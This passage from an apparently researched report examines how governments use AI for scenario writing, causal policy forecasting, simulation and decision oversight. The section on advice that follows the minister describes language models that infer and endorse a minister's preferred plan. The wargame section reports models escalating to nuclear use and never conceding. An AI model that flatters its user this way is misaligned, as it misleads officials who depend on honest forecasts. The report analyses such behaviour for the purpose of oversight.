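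Practitioners in the 2025 survey also worried about reliance on English-language and Western material, though their answers don't show how much this skews the results. The bias can enter at the first stage, when someone writes search terms in English, and grow at the second, when themes with many English articles look more important. Preseen's use of Amharic sources suggests that the model's own language skills are less of an obstacle. A team can therefore correct much of the imbalance by searching in the languages of the countries it is studying and counting its signals by country before grouping them. To find changes that nobody has written about, the team still has to interview people.

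### Scenarios that resemble each other

A set of scenarios tests a plan well only if the scenarios differ. Several experiments have measured how similar language models' answers to open questions are, though with short texts such as slogans and metaphors, not scenarios. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0.

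*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 open-ended questions, asking each question 50 times. It covered more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection had an average similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models to the same question averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Asking a second model may therefore add little variety, and governments that use different products could still overlook the same futures.

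That comparison makes the effect look larger than it is, because two answers to the same question share a subject and often a length and style, even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, with a setting meant to increase variety, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8. Some of the sameness is therefore real, but a score of 0.8 doesn't prove that two scenarios contain the same idea.

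Counting the ideas is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. People have made the same comparison since Heraclitus, so a high share alone doesn't show that models are less varied than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of them. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared models with people on standard creativity tests. The models' answers were much more similar to each other than people's were, even after the researchers controlled for their structure.

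Better prompts help somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and this increase could be due to chance. An official who asks for "surprising" scenarios, as the OPSI prompts do, may mostly get more surprising wording. It is safer to decide how the scenarios will differ before the model writes them, as Svenska kraftnät did by choosing its two axes first.

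### Counting what each side missed

A ministry can find out what its model overlooks by having people and the model write scenarios separately. A World Economic Forum method called FutureSlam already does part of this. Participants first write their own scenarios and then compare them with ones that an AI system has generated from the same trend material, according to Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum analysis explores AI-driven future planning for organisations*. A foresight team can turn the comparison into a count:

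1. Give both sides the same question, horizon and documents. The people finish before they see any of the model's drafts.
2. Ask someone who doesn't know the origin of each scenario to list its drivers, the forces that push the outcome one way or another, such as the price of hydrogen. This person merges drivers that mean the same thing.
3. Count the drivers that appear in both sets, only in the people's and only in the model's.
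4. Investigate every driver that appears in only one set. If only the model named it, look for evidence that it is real. If only the people did, find out whether the model lacked the document or ignored it.

In an invented example, the people list 18 drivers of Swedish electricity demand, the model generates 24, and 12 appear on both lists. The combined list has 30 drivers, including 6 that only the people listed and 12 that only the model generated.

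The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many drivers both searches missed. The model found 12 of the people's 18 drivers, or two-thirds. If its 24 drivers are two-thirds of all the relevant ones, there are 36 in total. The two lists together contain 30, so 6 are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two catches in the same way. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but people and models draw on much of the same material, so the number missing is probably higher.

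Two groups of officials would also write different lists, so the team should split the officials into two groups and run the model twice to tell whether the model is unusually narrow. If the two runs share nearly all their drivers while the two groups share only half of theirs, another group of people will probably add more new drivers than another run. Counting shared drivers gives each one equal weight, so someone still has to judge their importance. A driver that only one official noticed could matter more than all the others.

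### Who should do the thinking

Officials would still have reason to write scenarios themselves even if a model missed nothing. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, argues that forecasts and scenarios are often valuable because of the process that produces them. A person who has a language model write an essay misses the thinking that comes with drafting and redrafting, however good the essay is. Similarly, a scenario exercise gets experts and decision-makers to think together in a structured way about things they can't know. Harford cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. He concludes that we should think carefully before handing the task over entirely to machines.

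Foresight practitioners have a more practical reason to agree. Decision-makers are unlikely to act on scenarios they had no part in making, according to research that Persson and colleagues cite. They quote the scenario planner Pierre Wack, who warned in 1985 that material without roots in the organisation would be "like water on a stone".

The research on tournaments supports Harford's point only in part, because tournament participants learn when they were wrong, and nobody can score a scenario. His argument is also weaker where decision-makers weren't writing the scenarios themselves. Writing new ones takes weeks, which few ministers can spare. A minister who relied on consultants loses nothing when a model writes the scenarios instead, but junior officials who used to write them lose a way of learning the subject.

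AI can also let more people take part. Persson and colleagues tried this in Borås, Sweden, with a municipal energy and environmental company that was planning its future recycling system. Ten of its managers spent a day on scenarios, working from a table of seven themes, such as energy prices and who is responsible for waste. Each theme had two or three possible directions, which allowed 288 combinations.

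Two groups each chose one direction per theme and named their future. A facilitator turned the choices into a prompt, and ChatGPT wrote the scenario on the spot. The groups then discussed what the scenario would mean for the company, including which new capabilities it would need, and the facilitators used the answers in the company's strategy. Experts would normally have taken the choices away and returned later with a finished scenario.

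Persson and colleagues criticise that older practice because participants can't see how the scenarios are made. Their own workshop only partly solved this problem, since the managers listened to a presentation while ChatGPT was writing. Both groups also chose more reuse and as much recycling as possible, so neither scenario tested what the company would do if recycling stalled. A facilitator could have asked one group to choose again, which would have taken only a few minutes. The ten managers were also a small and senior group. The same method would work with refuse collectors or residents, who may know better why people don't sort their waste.

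Whether participation widens depends on how governments use the savings. If costs fall by 60%, as in the Australian pilot, the budget for one exercise would cover two and a half. A government could spend the savings on workshops in Luleå and Malmö as well as Stockholm, where participants would choose the uncertainties before the model drafts anything and argue about the plan afterwards. It could also keep the money and have two officials produce the scenarios alone, in which case Harford's objection would apply in full.

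## Forecasting what a policy would cause

Scenarios let a ministry try out a policy in several futures. To choose between policies, it also has to know what difference each would make. A causal forecast gives the probability of an outcome if a government brings about an event, other things equal. An AI forecaster can have an excellent record on elections and interest rates and still be bad at causal forecasts, because it is often possible to predict what will happen without knowing why.

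Governments have made badly wrong causal forecasts without using AI. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a 2014 reform of probation, the supervision of offenders outside prison. The British Ministry of Justice handed low- and medium-risk cases to 21 private companies, paid them by results and forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but those who did reoffend committed 22% more offences each, which outweighed the fall. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. The ministry ran no pilot that kept some areas under the old system for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise in offences the reform caused.

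### How a helpful subsidy can look harmful

Suppose a government is considering a subsidy for employers and asks how likely a recession is if it goes ahead. In this invented example, there is a 30% chance of a financial crisis. Governments adopt the subsidy in 80% of crises but in only 10% of calm periods. The risk of recession is as follows:

| | With the subsidy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 55% | 60% |
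| Calm | 10% | 15% |

The subsidy lowers the risk by 5 percentage points in either case. But here is what someone would see who looked back over 1,000 such periods:

| | Periods with the subsidy | Recessions in them | Periods without it | Recessions in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 240 | 132 | 60 | 36 |
| Calm | 70 | 7 | 630 | 94.5 |
| Total | 310 | 139 (45%) | 690 | 130.5 (19%) |

The 45% and 19% are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome in cases where another event also happens. Both numbers are correct, but a minister who mistook them for the subsidy's effect would conclude that it more than doubles the risk of recession. The difference arises because 77% of periods with the subsidy are crises, compared with 9% of periods without it.

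For a causal forecast, both options need the same mix of crisis and calm:

- With the subsidy: 0.3 × 55% + 0.7 × 10% = 23.5%
- Without it: 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 15% = 28.5%

In general, for an outcome Y, a policy X and background conditions z (here crisis or calm):

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z)

The "do" means someone sets X rather than just observing it. The conditional forecast P(Y | X) uses the same formula with P(z | X) in place of P(z), so it gives crises too much weight whenever governments tend to act in crises.

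The formula gives the right answer only if z includes everything that affects both the decision and the outcome. If governments also adopt subsidies when banks privately warn them of trouble, separating crises from calm periods isn't enough. The formula also gives the wrong answer if z includes consequences of the policy. A forecaster who holds employment constant leaves out the part of the subsidy's effect that comes from the jobs it saved.

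Forecasting contests reward the conditional answer. In the periods when the government adopts the subsidy, a recession follows 45% of the time, so a forecaster who says 23.5% would have an expected Brier score about 0.046 worse than one who says 45%. This difference is more than twice superforecasters' lead over the best AI systems in January 2026.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) explains that observers can check a conditional forecast only for the condition that comes about. Its example is the temperature projections that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, publishes for different levels of air pollution. Only one of those levels will occur, so nobody will ever measure the temperature under the others.

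### What AI forecasters do with an "if"

AI forecasters have had trouble even with conditional questions. In late 2026, people at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that the institute's tests about a year earlier had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand the questions. The experts expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters, and they wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average smart person. The institute is preparing a benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months. Until then, the evidence is a second-hand account of systems that have since been replaced by better ones.

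The main suppliers sell conditional forecasts anyway. According to FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, its system forecasts both branches together to keep them consistent. This is useful, but consistent forecasts, such as 45% and 19%, can still differ for reasons other than the policy's effect.

Alexander describes turning conditional forecasts into causal ones by adding earlier causes as further conditions, just as the example above separated crisis from calm. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations. No team of people would forecast them all, but an AI system could, at a higher cost. At least one company already tries something similar, though no study shows how well it works. The method can't adjust for a cause that nobody thought to include.

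### Replaying a game with one change

To score causal forecasts, researchers need to run the same scenario with and without the change being tested. The institute uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations found cities, trade, do research and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave language models a written report of a game at turn 60 and asked them about turns 90 to 270. For the causal questions, the researchers copied the saved game, made one change and let the computer play on. The change was either turning one civilisation into a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury.

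On average, all nine models forecast the changed game better when the researchers told them about the change, though the gains were small. In a separate test of Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score was 0.165 when the "if" described a change that made no difference, almost the same as without it (0.169). When the civilisation really became a republic, the score was 0.360, which is worse than always answering 50%. The model evidently responded to the content of the change, not just the word "if", but it forecast the result poorly. Lee and colleagues describe these trials as demonstrations rather than a full test.

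Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, have since run a much larger test in the same game, with 475 worlds, 11 language models and 11 kinds of change. They scored the predicted size of each effect like this:

score = 1 − (sum of |predicted effect − actual effect|) / (sum of |actual effect|)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. If a change gives a civilisation 10 extra cities and the model predicts 25, the error is 15 cities and the score is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5.

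In the main setting, all 11 models scored below zero. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08, followed by GLM-5.3 at −0.25, and the other nine were below −0.3. Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but they often overestimated its size. Depending on the model, 17 to 35% of the predictions in the right direction were more than twice the actual effect. Models also adjusted their forecasts about as much for placebo changes, which had almost no effect, as for real ones.

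Models that were better at ordinary forecasting weren't reliably better at predicting a policy's effects. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities but worse than Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at predicting the direction of effects. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues had four models advise another model that was playing the game. Advice from Opus 5 and Sol improved its plans, while advice from Kimi K3, which was better than both at ordinary forecasting, seems to have made them slightly worse.

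Sol did much better when it knew the game's rules. Its score rose from −0.60 without help to 0.13 with tools, a manual of the rules and a list of regularities from 447 other worlds. Ministries have no such manual for their economies, although they may have something close for their tax systems.

Forecasting a policy's effect also requires forecasting what would happen without it, and more capable models can be worse at this. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested models on series that grow faster and faster and may then turn, including epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation. On 1,339 measles seasons in US states between 1928 and 1962, more capable models gave better probability ranges two weeks ahead but worse ones at 16 and 20 weeks, because they raised the upper end of the range in line with the trend. Scoring the same kind of forecast as a yes-or-no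 question hid the problem. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6's output mentioned that a currency reform could end Brazil's hyperinflation of the late 1980s, but its central forecast followed the trend and was about seven million times too high.

Telling the models what they were forecasting fixed the problem in their COVID-19 forecasts but did not improve their hyperinflation forecasts. A health ministry that judged its policy against a forecast with this problem would credit the policy with ending a wave that was about to end anyway.

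### Forecasts of real trials

The best evidence in favour of AI forecasting comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a policy. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave language models without web access the plans that economists had registered before their trials. The study compared the models' forecasts with results that came out after the models' training ended. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

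The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 5 points on a school test whose scores have a standard deviation of 100. Because trial effects are usually small, even simple guesses can come close. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models' 80% ranges contained the result about 80% of the time, and the ranges were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

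These good results are hard to reconcile with the scores in Freeciv. Part of the reason may be that Vivalt tested a newer model. A more likely reason is that economists have published thousands of trials of cash grants, training courses and reminders, so a model can learn roughly how large their effects are. In Freeciv, the effect of a change also depends on how several rivals respond over many turns. If that is right, a ministry can put some trust in an AI forecast of how a reminder letter affects tax payments, but much less in a forecast of the effects of sanctions.

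A trial also measures only the effect on the people in it. A grant to 1,000 Japanese families doesn't change rents or taxes, but a grant to every family might. Vivalt's results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would forecast the national effect.

### Running the policy in a simulation

Planners can also test a policy in a model of the system it would affect. Pérez-Ortiz notes that governments have long relied on climate simulations and used epidemic models during the COVID-19 pandemic. A climate model calculates how the atmosphere and oceans respond to a given amount of greenhouse gas, and an economic model calculates how households and firms respond to a new tax. Svenska kraftnät used a model of the Swedish grid to test the effect of adding 500 megawatts at each bottleneck. Some operators keep a digital twin, a software copy of one particular system, such as a power grid,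 which they update with measurements.

In a simulation the planner makes the change directly, so a hidden crisis can't have prompted it. The result is therefore a causal forecast, but it holds for the real world only as far as the model's equations do. Unlike the laws of physics, people's behaviour may change when a policy does. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that this can make a model fitted to behaviour under an old policy fail under a new one.

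Agent-based models try to represent people's behaviour more directly, by simulating thousands of people or firms that each make their own decisions. Until recently, the modeller had to write the rules for those decisions. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) calls this a bottleneck, because modellers must think of every relevant factor in advance. A language model can make these decisions instead. A ministry could describe a 44-year-old nurse in Luleå with electric heating, ask the model whether she would run her washing machine at night if daytime prices doubled, and repeat this for 10,000 invented Swedes.

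A simulation's answers will sound plausible, and too many researchers have tested them no further. *GPS-Bench* (2026), which scores simulated political actors against the recorded actions of real ones, cites a review of 35 simulation studies in which 15 relied on plausibility alone. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy tests don't work here because nobody can observe the effects of policies that governments didn't choose. It compares an unvalidated simulation to a "Magic 8 Ball", a fortune-telling toy.

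Experiments partly solve this problem, since they show what happens with and without a treatment. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three language models to simulate an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. How closely the simulated answers resembled the real ones was only weakly related to how well they reproduced the effect of the treatment. Choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers sometimes made the estimated effects less accurate. Two more experiments, with 20,785 people in 12 and 27 countries, showed the same pattern.

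A simulation can be wrong about how many people support a policy and still correctly predict how an argument would change that support. Suppose 40% of people support a tax, and 44% do after reading an argument for it. A simulation that gives 50% and 54% is 10 points too high both times, but it gets the 4-point effect exactly right. Another that gives 42% both times is only 2 points off each figure, but it misses the effect.

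Simulated people can also be more sensible than real ones. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared survey respondents with language-model copies of them. In one part of the study, 99.8% of the copies gave the answer that experts in decision-making recommend, compared with 71.5% of the people. A ministry that tested automatic pension enrolment on such copies might wrongly conclude that nobody needs it, because the copies would all enrol on their own.

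Simulations can still help officials find weaknesses in a plan. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study in emergency preparedness, reports that policymakers were dissatisfied with tabletop exercises and older agent-based models, which handled people's reactions to one another poorly. It found that language-model simulations could be useful to them under the right conditions. For example, if simulated residents all head for the same bridge, officials can check the bridge even if they don't trust the simulation's percentages.

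### Language models in simulated crises

Foreign and defence ministries have a particular interest in simulation because they can't test a nuclear threat on a small scale first. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from a list of actions that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when random accidents in the game escalated an already extreme choice.

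No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when losing. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with a time limit, in which it escalated much further. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to pick from fixed options and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, and every model chose actual use in less than 2%. When the same question was asked five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United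 States in otherwise identical situations, though some of that difference may reflect real doctrine.

The rates of nuclear use in the two studies are very different, partly because Payne's figures are per game and each side made about 16 choices in a game. At 2% per choice, a player would use a nuclear weapon in about 28% of games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). That is still far below 64%, so most of the difference must come from the models and the set-up, such as having an opponent to beat.

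Neither study shows how likely a real government is to escalate. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models'. Payne cites an earlier US–China wargame in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Payne considers such simulations a powerful tool, but only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

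The missing concessions are a serious problem for anyone testing a threat. A threat works only if the other side backs down, as the Soviet Union did over Cuba in 1962. If the simulated opponent never makes concessions, the simulation will show every threat failing. A planner can reasonably use these games to collect moves and misunderstandings for a human team to discuss. In several of Payne's games, for instance, a player dismissed an opponent with a record of restraint shortly before that opponent struck. The planner should also rerun each game with other models, countries and deadlines, because a result that changes with them reflects the set-up more than the crisis.

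### What to demand of a causal forecast

A supplier should state each step by which the policy is supposed to work and attach a number to it. For the subsidy, the steps are that employers who receive it keep more staff, the staff go on spending, and their spending keeps other firms in business. Officials can check the first step within months, long before they know whether there will be a recession. Gilbert writes that in the probation reform, data on reoffending took two years to arrive and nobody could attribute them to a particular company. Writing out the steps beforehand would have shown that the ministry couldn't measure the results it planned to pay for.

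A language model can reach the right answer through wrong steps, so a fluent explanation isn't enough. When Li and colleagues had models predict intermediate stages in Freeciv, 4.7% to 9.5% of the predictions beat the reference forecast on the final answer but not on those stages.

The supplier should also compare the forecast with natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule gave a policy to some people and not to others. In the Bangladeshi flood scheme, families without an account at one payment company got no early cash, which gave researchers a comparison group. A ministry can use Vivalt's method and collect trials and natural experiments on its subject whose results came out after the model's training ended. It then gives the system only the descriptions and scores the forecasts with the formula from the Freeciv test. A score below zero means the forecasts are less accurate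 than assuming that policies do nothing. The ministry can also include a placebo, a change that should have no effect, such as moving the subsidy office to another building. If this changes the forecast of a recession, the system is overreacting.

Finally, officials should find out how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. In the subsidy example, the risk of recession is 5 percentage points lower with the subsidy when crisis and calm periods are compared separately. Suppose that healthy banks lower the risk by 20 points, and that banks are healthy in 75% of periods with the subsidy and 50% of those without it, in both crisis and calm. That difference alone would produce the 5-point gap (0.25 × 20), and the subsidy would have done nothing. Finance ministry officials will have some idea whether this is plausible. If it is, they will learn more from a pilot in a few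 regions than from another forecast.

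## Whether policymakers stay in control

A forecast that passes these checks still goes to a minister, who signs the decision and defends it in parliament. But the signature is weak evidence of meaningful human control, which requires that people understand the advice, can reject it without severe consequences and answer for the result. Ministers can keep all their formal powers even when any of these conditions is no longer met.

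### Two conditions for control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from arguments over autonomous weapons. Many governments and scholars agreed that humans should keep such control over the use of force, but they had no detailed account of what this required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They borrowed from Fischer and Ravizza, two philosophers of free will, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia that stops someone from going out to rescue a neighbour, however good the reasons for going, fails the first condition. Brainwashing fails the second, because the person acts on somebody else's reasons.

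This gives two conditions for a system made up of people and machines. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so that its behaviour would change if either did. One of the paper's examples is an image classifier that could always tell wolves from huskies, but did so by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Good results therefore don't prove that a system is tracking the right thing.

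The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can do and what its use may lead to. The same person must also understand that others may rightly blame them for the outcome. Nobody meets this condition if the programmers know the machine's weaknesses but leave the moral decisions to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the machine.

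Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for it because they chose to drink. Similarly, a flood trigger that releases money without further approval can be under human control if the people who agreed on the threshold knew how often it would fail and expect to answer for those failures.

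Policymakers can stay in control and still make bad decisions. A minister who knowingly picks a slanted forecast to justify a bad policy is in control, just as a commander who knowingly uses a weapon unlawfully is in control of the weapon.

### Applying the conditions to a minister

Suppose the energy minister receives the AI forecast imagined earlier, a 10% chance that Swedish electricity demand reaches 300 TWh by 2045, with a recommendation to lower the national target.

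Officials can test whether the forecast depends on the facts by changing one of them. They could tell the system that two large steel companies have signed long-term power contracts, and then that both have cancelled them. If the 10% forecast hardly changes, the system is probably basing it on something else, such as an old official projection. Language models that copy the market price on ForecastBench have much the same fault as the classifier that looked for snow.

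The recommendation must also depend on the minister's aims. Officials can test this by asking for it several times, each time giving a different top priority for the minister, such as jobs in the north, household bills or emissions. If the recommendation never changes, lowering the target may be the best option for all three, but it's more likely that the system isn't taking the minister's aims into account. Officials need only the test about facts to check a probability that comes without a recommendation, which is a good argument for buying forecasts alone.

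Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons but don't specify whose. They accept that it may properly follow legislators or designers instead of its operator. A system that helps the minister quietly lower parliament's target may be tracking the minister's reasons at the expense of parliament's.

Tracing is harder to satisfy because knowledge of the system and responsibility for the decision can lie with different people, as with programmers and commanders. The supplier's engineers know that nobody has checked a 20-year AI forecast against what happened, but they leave the decision to the ministry. The minister expects to take the blame, but has read that AI now matches the best human forecasters and doesn't know that this holds only for questions a few months ahead. A ministry could combine knowledge and responsibility by naming one official, such as the head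 of analysis, who knows the system's record, can stop a recommendation from going forward and will have to explain it if it turns out badly.

A minister can't personally check everything in an AI forecast, just as a pilot can't personally check everything in an aircraft. The pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, but still has a duty to find out beforehand whether the aircraft's systems will allow the right action in an emergency. Designers have a duty to make that check possible. For a ministry, this means refusing a system whose sources and assumptions its own analysts can't examine. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, adds that governments cannot shift public responsibility onto their vendors. A contract may entitle the ministry to a refund for a bad forecast, but voters will still blame the minister for the consequences, such as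 a power shortage.

The philosophical account is limited as a guide for ministries because it sets out what people must be able to do without testing whether they can do it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge this problem, warning that commanders won't become able to judge a complex weapon just because official procedures require it.

### How well people oversee algorithms

Much of the evidence on whether policymakers stay in control is discouraging. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require human input to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the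 algorithm, understand how it works and avoid depending on it.

Green then compared these hopes with research on what people do. Many studies have found automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less. People miss a problem because the system gave no alert, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. In London, police officers whose job was to oversee live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were, although they had no orders to follow the system.

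People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. American judges often overrule an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. Green reports that these decisions usually do harm by putting more people in jail, and that judges are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. So letting people overrule an algorithm can add a bias that its advice didn't contain.

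At least one evaluation, of a child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is encouraging because it found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Green mentions it but gives it little weight against the rest of the evidence.

Some of the review's conclusions are too broad for foresight. Most of its cases concern front-line staff who judge one person after another, with little time for each, whereas a minister deciding on a power grid has months and a department full of analysts. "Harm" is also partly a matter of opinion when a judge overrules an algorithm, because the judge may be weighing something it was never meant to predict. The review also predates modern language models, which can answer questions about their advice, although fluent answers may only make people trust that advice more.

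Working conditions probably matter a great deal. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that earlier studies found that complex tasks and time pressure can increase overreliance, and that automation bias falls when people have to justify themselves to others. Ministers answer to parliament and the press, which should help. An analyst who has an afternoon to turn a model's output into a briefing has a complex task, little time and no one to justify it to. If automation bias enters a ministry, it will probably enter at this stage, and a minister who sees only the well-written briefing may not notice it.

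### When overruling lowers accuracy

Officials who overrule a model exercise control over its forecasts, but they can also make them less accurate. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. If a ministry's officials reverse 20 of its answers, correcting eight wrong ones and discarding 12 right ones, the ministry ends up with 80 + 8 − 12 = 76 right answers.

These officials are twice as good as chance at finding errors, but the model is right so often that most of the answers they doubt are still sound. If they had picked 20 answers at random, they would have corrected about four errors and discarded 16 sound answers, leaving 68 correct.

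For a doubt to be right more often than wrong, it has to be much more common when the model errs. If the model is right with probability p, overruling raises accuracy only when

P(doubt | model wrong) / P(doubt | model right) > p / (1 − p)

Here the officials doubted 8 of the 20 wrong answers (40%) and 12 of the 80 right ones (15%), a ratio of about 2.7. At 80% accuracy they need a ratio above 4. If the ministry buys a better model that is right 95% of the time, they need a ratio above 19:

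| Who overrules | Model alone | Errors corrected | Sound answers discarded | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officials | 80 | 8 | 12 | 76 |
| Chance (20 random cases) | 80 | 4 | 16 | 68 |
| The same officials, better model | 95 | 2 | 14 | 83 |

As models improve, then, people who go on doubting at the same rate do more damage.

Officials may still be right to overrule the AI, because the count treats all errors as equally bad. If the eight errors they corrected were missed warnings of a power shortage, and discarding the 12 correct answers only led to some unnecessary preparation, the officials did well. Overruling does more good than harm whenever the average error they correct would have done more than one and a half times as much harm as the average error they introduce.

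Officials can also average the model's probability with their own, which keeps their knowledge in the forecast without relying on it entirely. Suppose the model gives a shortage a 20% chance, an official thinks 60%, and the ministry uses the average of 40%. If the true chance is 35%, the average adds 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, while the model's figure would add 0.0225 and the official's 0.0625. If the model's 20% is correct, the average adds 0.04, while replacing the forecast with the official's figure would add 0.16.

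Some losses of accuracy are worth accepting. A government may prefer 76 right answers from officials who can explain their reasoning to 80 from a system that none of them understands, particularly where citizens have a right to an explanation. But it should know how much accuracy it is giving up, which it can measure on short-range questions by recording both sets of answers and checking them against what happened. It can't do this for questions about 2045. Nobody has shown whether officials or AI systems are more accurate at that range, so the case for human judgment there has to rest on responsibility and values.

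### Advice that follows the minister

One danger is that policymakers follow AI forecasts too readily. Another is that the forecasts reflect what policymakers want to hear. Language models tend to agree with the person asking, and a prompt from a minister's office often reveals the answer the office would like.

An AI system's endorsement of a plan is weak evidence that the plan is sound if the system can infer that the minister favours it. In an invented example, half of the plans that a minister favours are sound. A system that has no information about the minister's preferences endorses 80% of the sound plans and 30% of the bad ones, so its endorsement raises the chance that a plan is sound from 50% to 73%. A system that can infer those preferences endorses 95% of the sound plans and 80% of the bad ones. It endorses more plans, but its endorsement raises the chance only to 54%.

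Asking the same question repeatedly makes this worse. If a system's answers vary and each has a 30% chance of favouring the minister's plan, asking five times gives an 83% chance of at least one favourable answer (1 − 0.7⁵). An adviser who forwards only that answer may not feel dishonest, since people naturally ask for more work on a conclusion they dislike and stop once they get one they like.

Such a system tracks the minister's reasons but no longer tracks the facts. Human advisers flatter ministers too, but the problem is easier to remedy in a machine. Officials can leave the minister's preference out of the prompt, decide beforehand how many times to run the question, and keep every answer. They can also ask the question twice, once as if the minister supported the plan and once as if the minister opposed it. Any difference between the two probabilities of success measures how far the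 user's preference sways the forecast.

### A number that steers policy without AI

Ministers can understand a forecast, doubt it and still have to act on it. The clearest cases are in public finance and date from long before language models.

Euro countries have to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, but in Frankel's study official budget forecasts three years ahead were too optimistic by an average of 1.5% of GDP. If officials forecast a deficit of 2.5% in three years, their finance minister appears to be within the limit, but an average error would put the deficit at 4%. The minister can cut taxes if the forecast is 2.5% but would come under pressure to raise them if it were 3.1%, even though that difference of 0.6 percentage points is much smaller than the average error.

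In Britain, the Office for Budget Responsibility, which is independent of ministers, makes the forecasts that show whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal rules. Politicians and journalists call the margin "headroom". In an example with invented figures, a rule requires the budget to balance in a future year, the forecast shows £10 billion of headroom, and forecasts for that year miss by an average of £40 billion, in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the chance of meeting the rule is about 58%.

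Now suppose that a routine update lowers the forecast by £12 billion, turning £10 billion of headroom into a £2 billion shortfall. The chance of meeting the rule falls only modestly, from 58% to 48%. But the government now counts as breaking its rule, so the finance minister has to find £2 billion in tax rises or spending cuts, which raise the chance of meeting the rule by less than two percentage points. The minister chooses the measures and parliament votes on them, but the forecast determined that they were needed this year and roughly how large they had to be.

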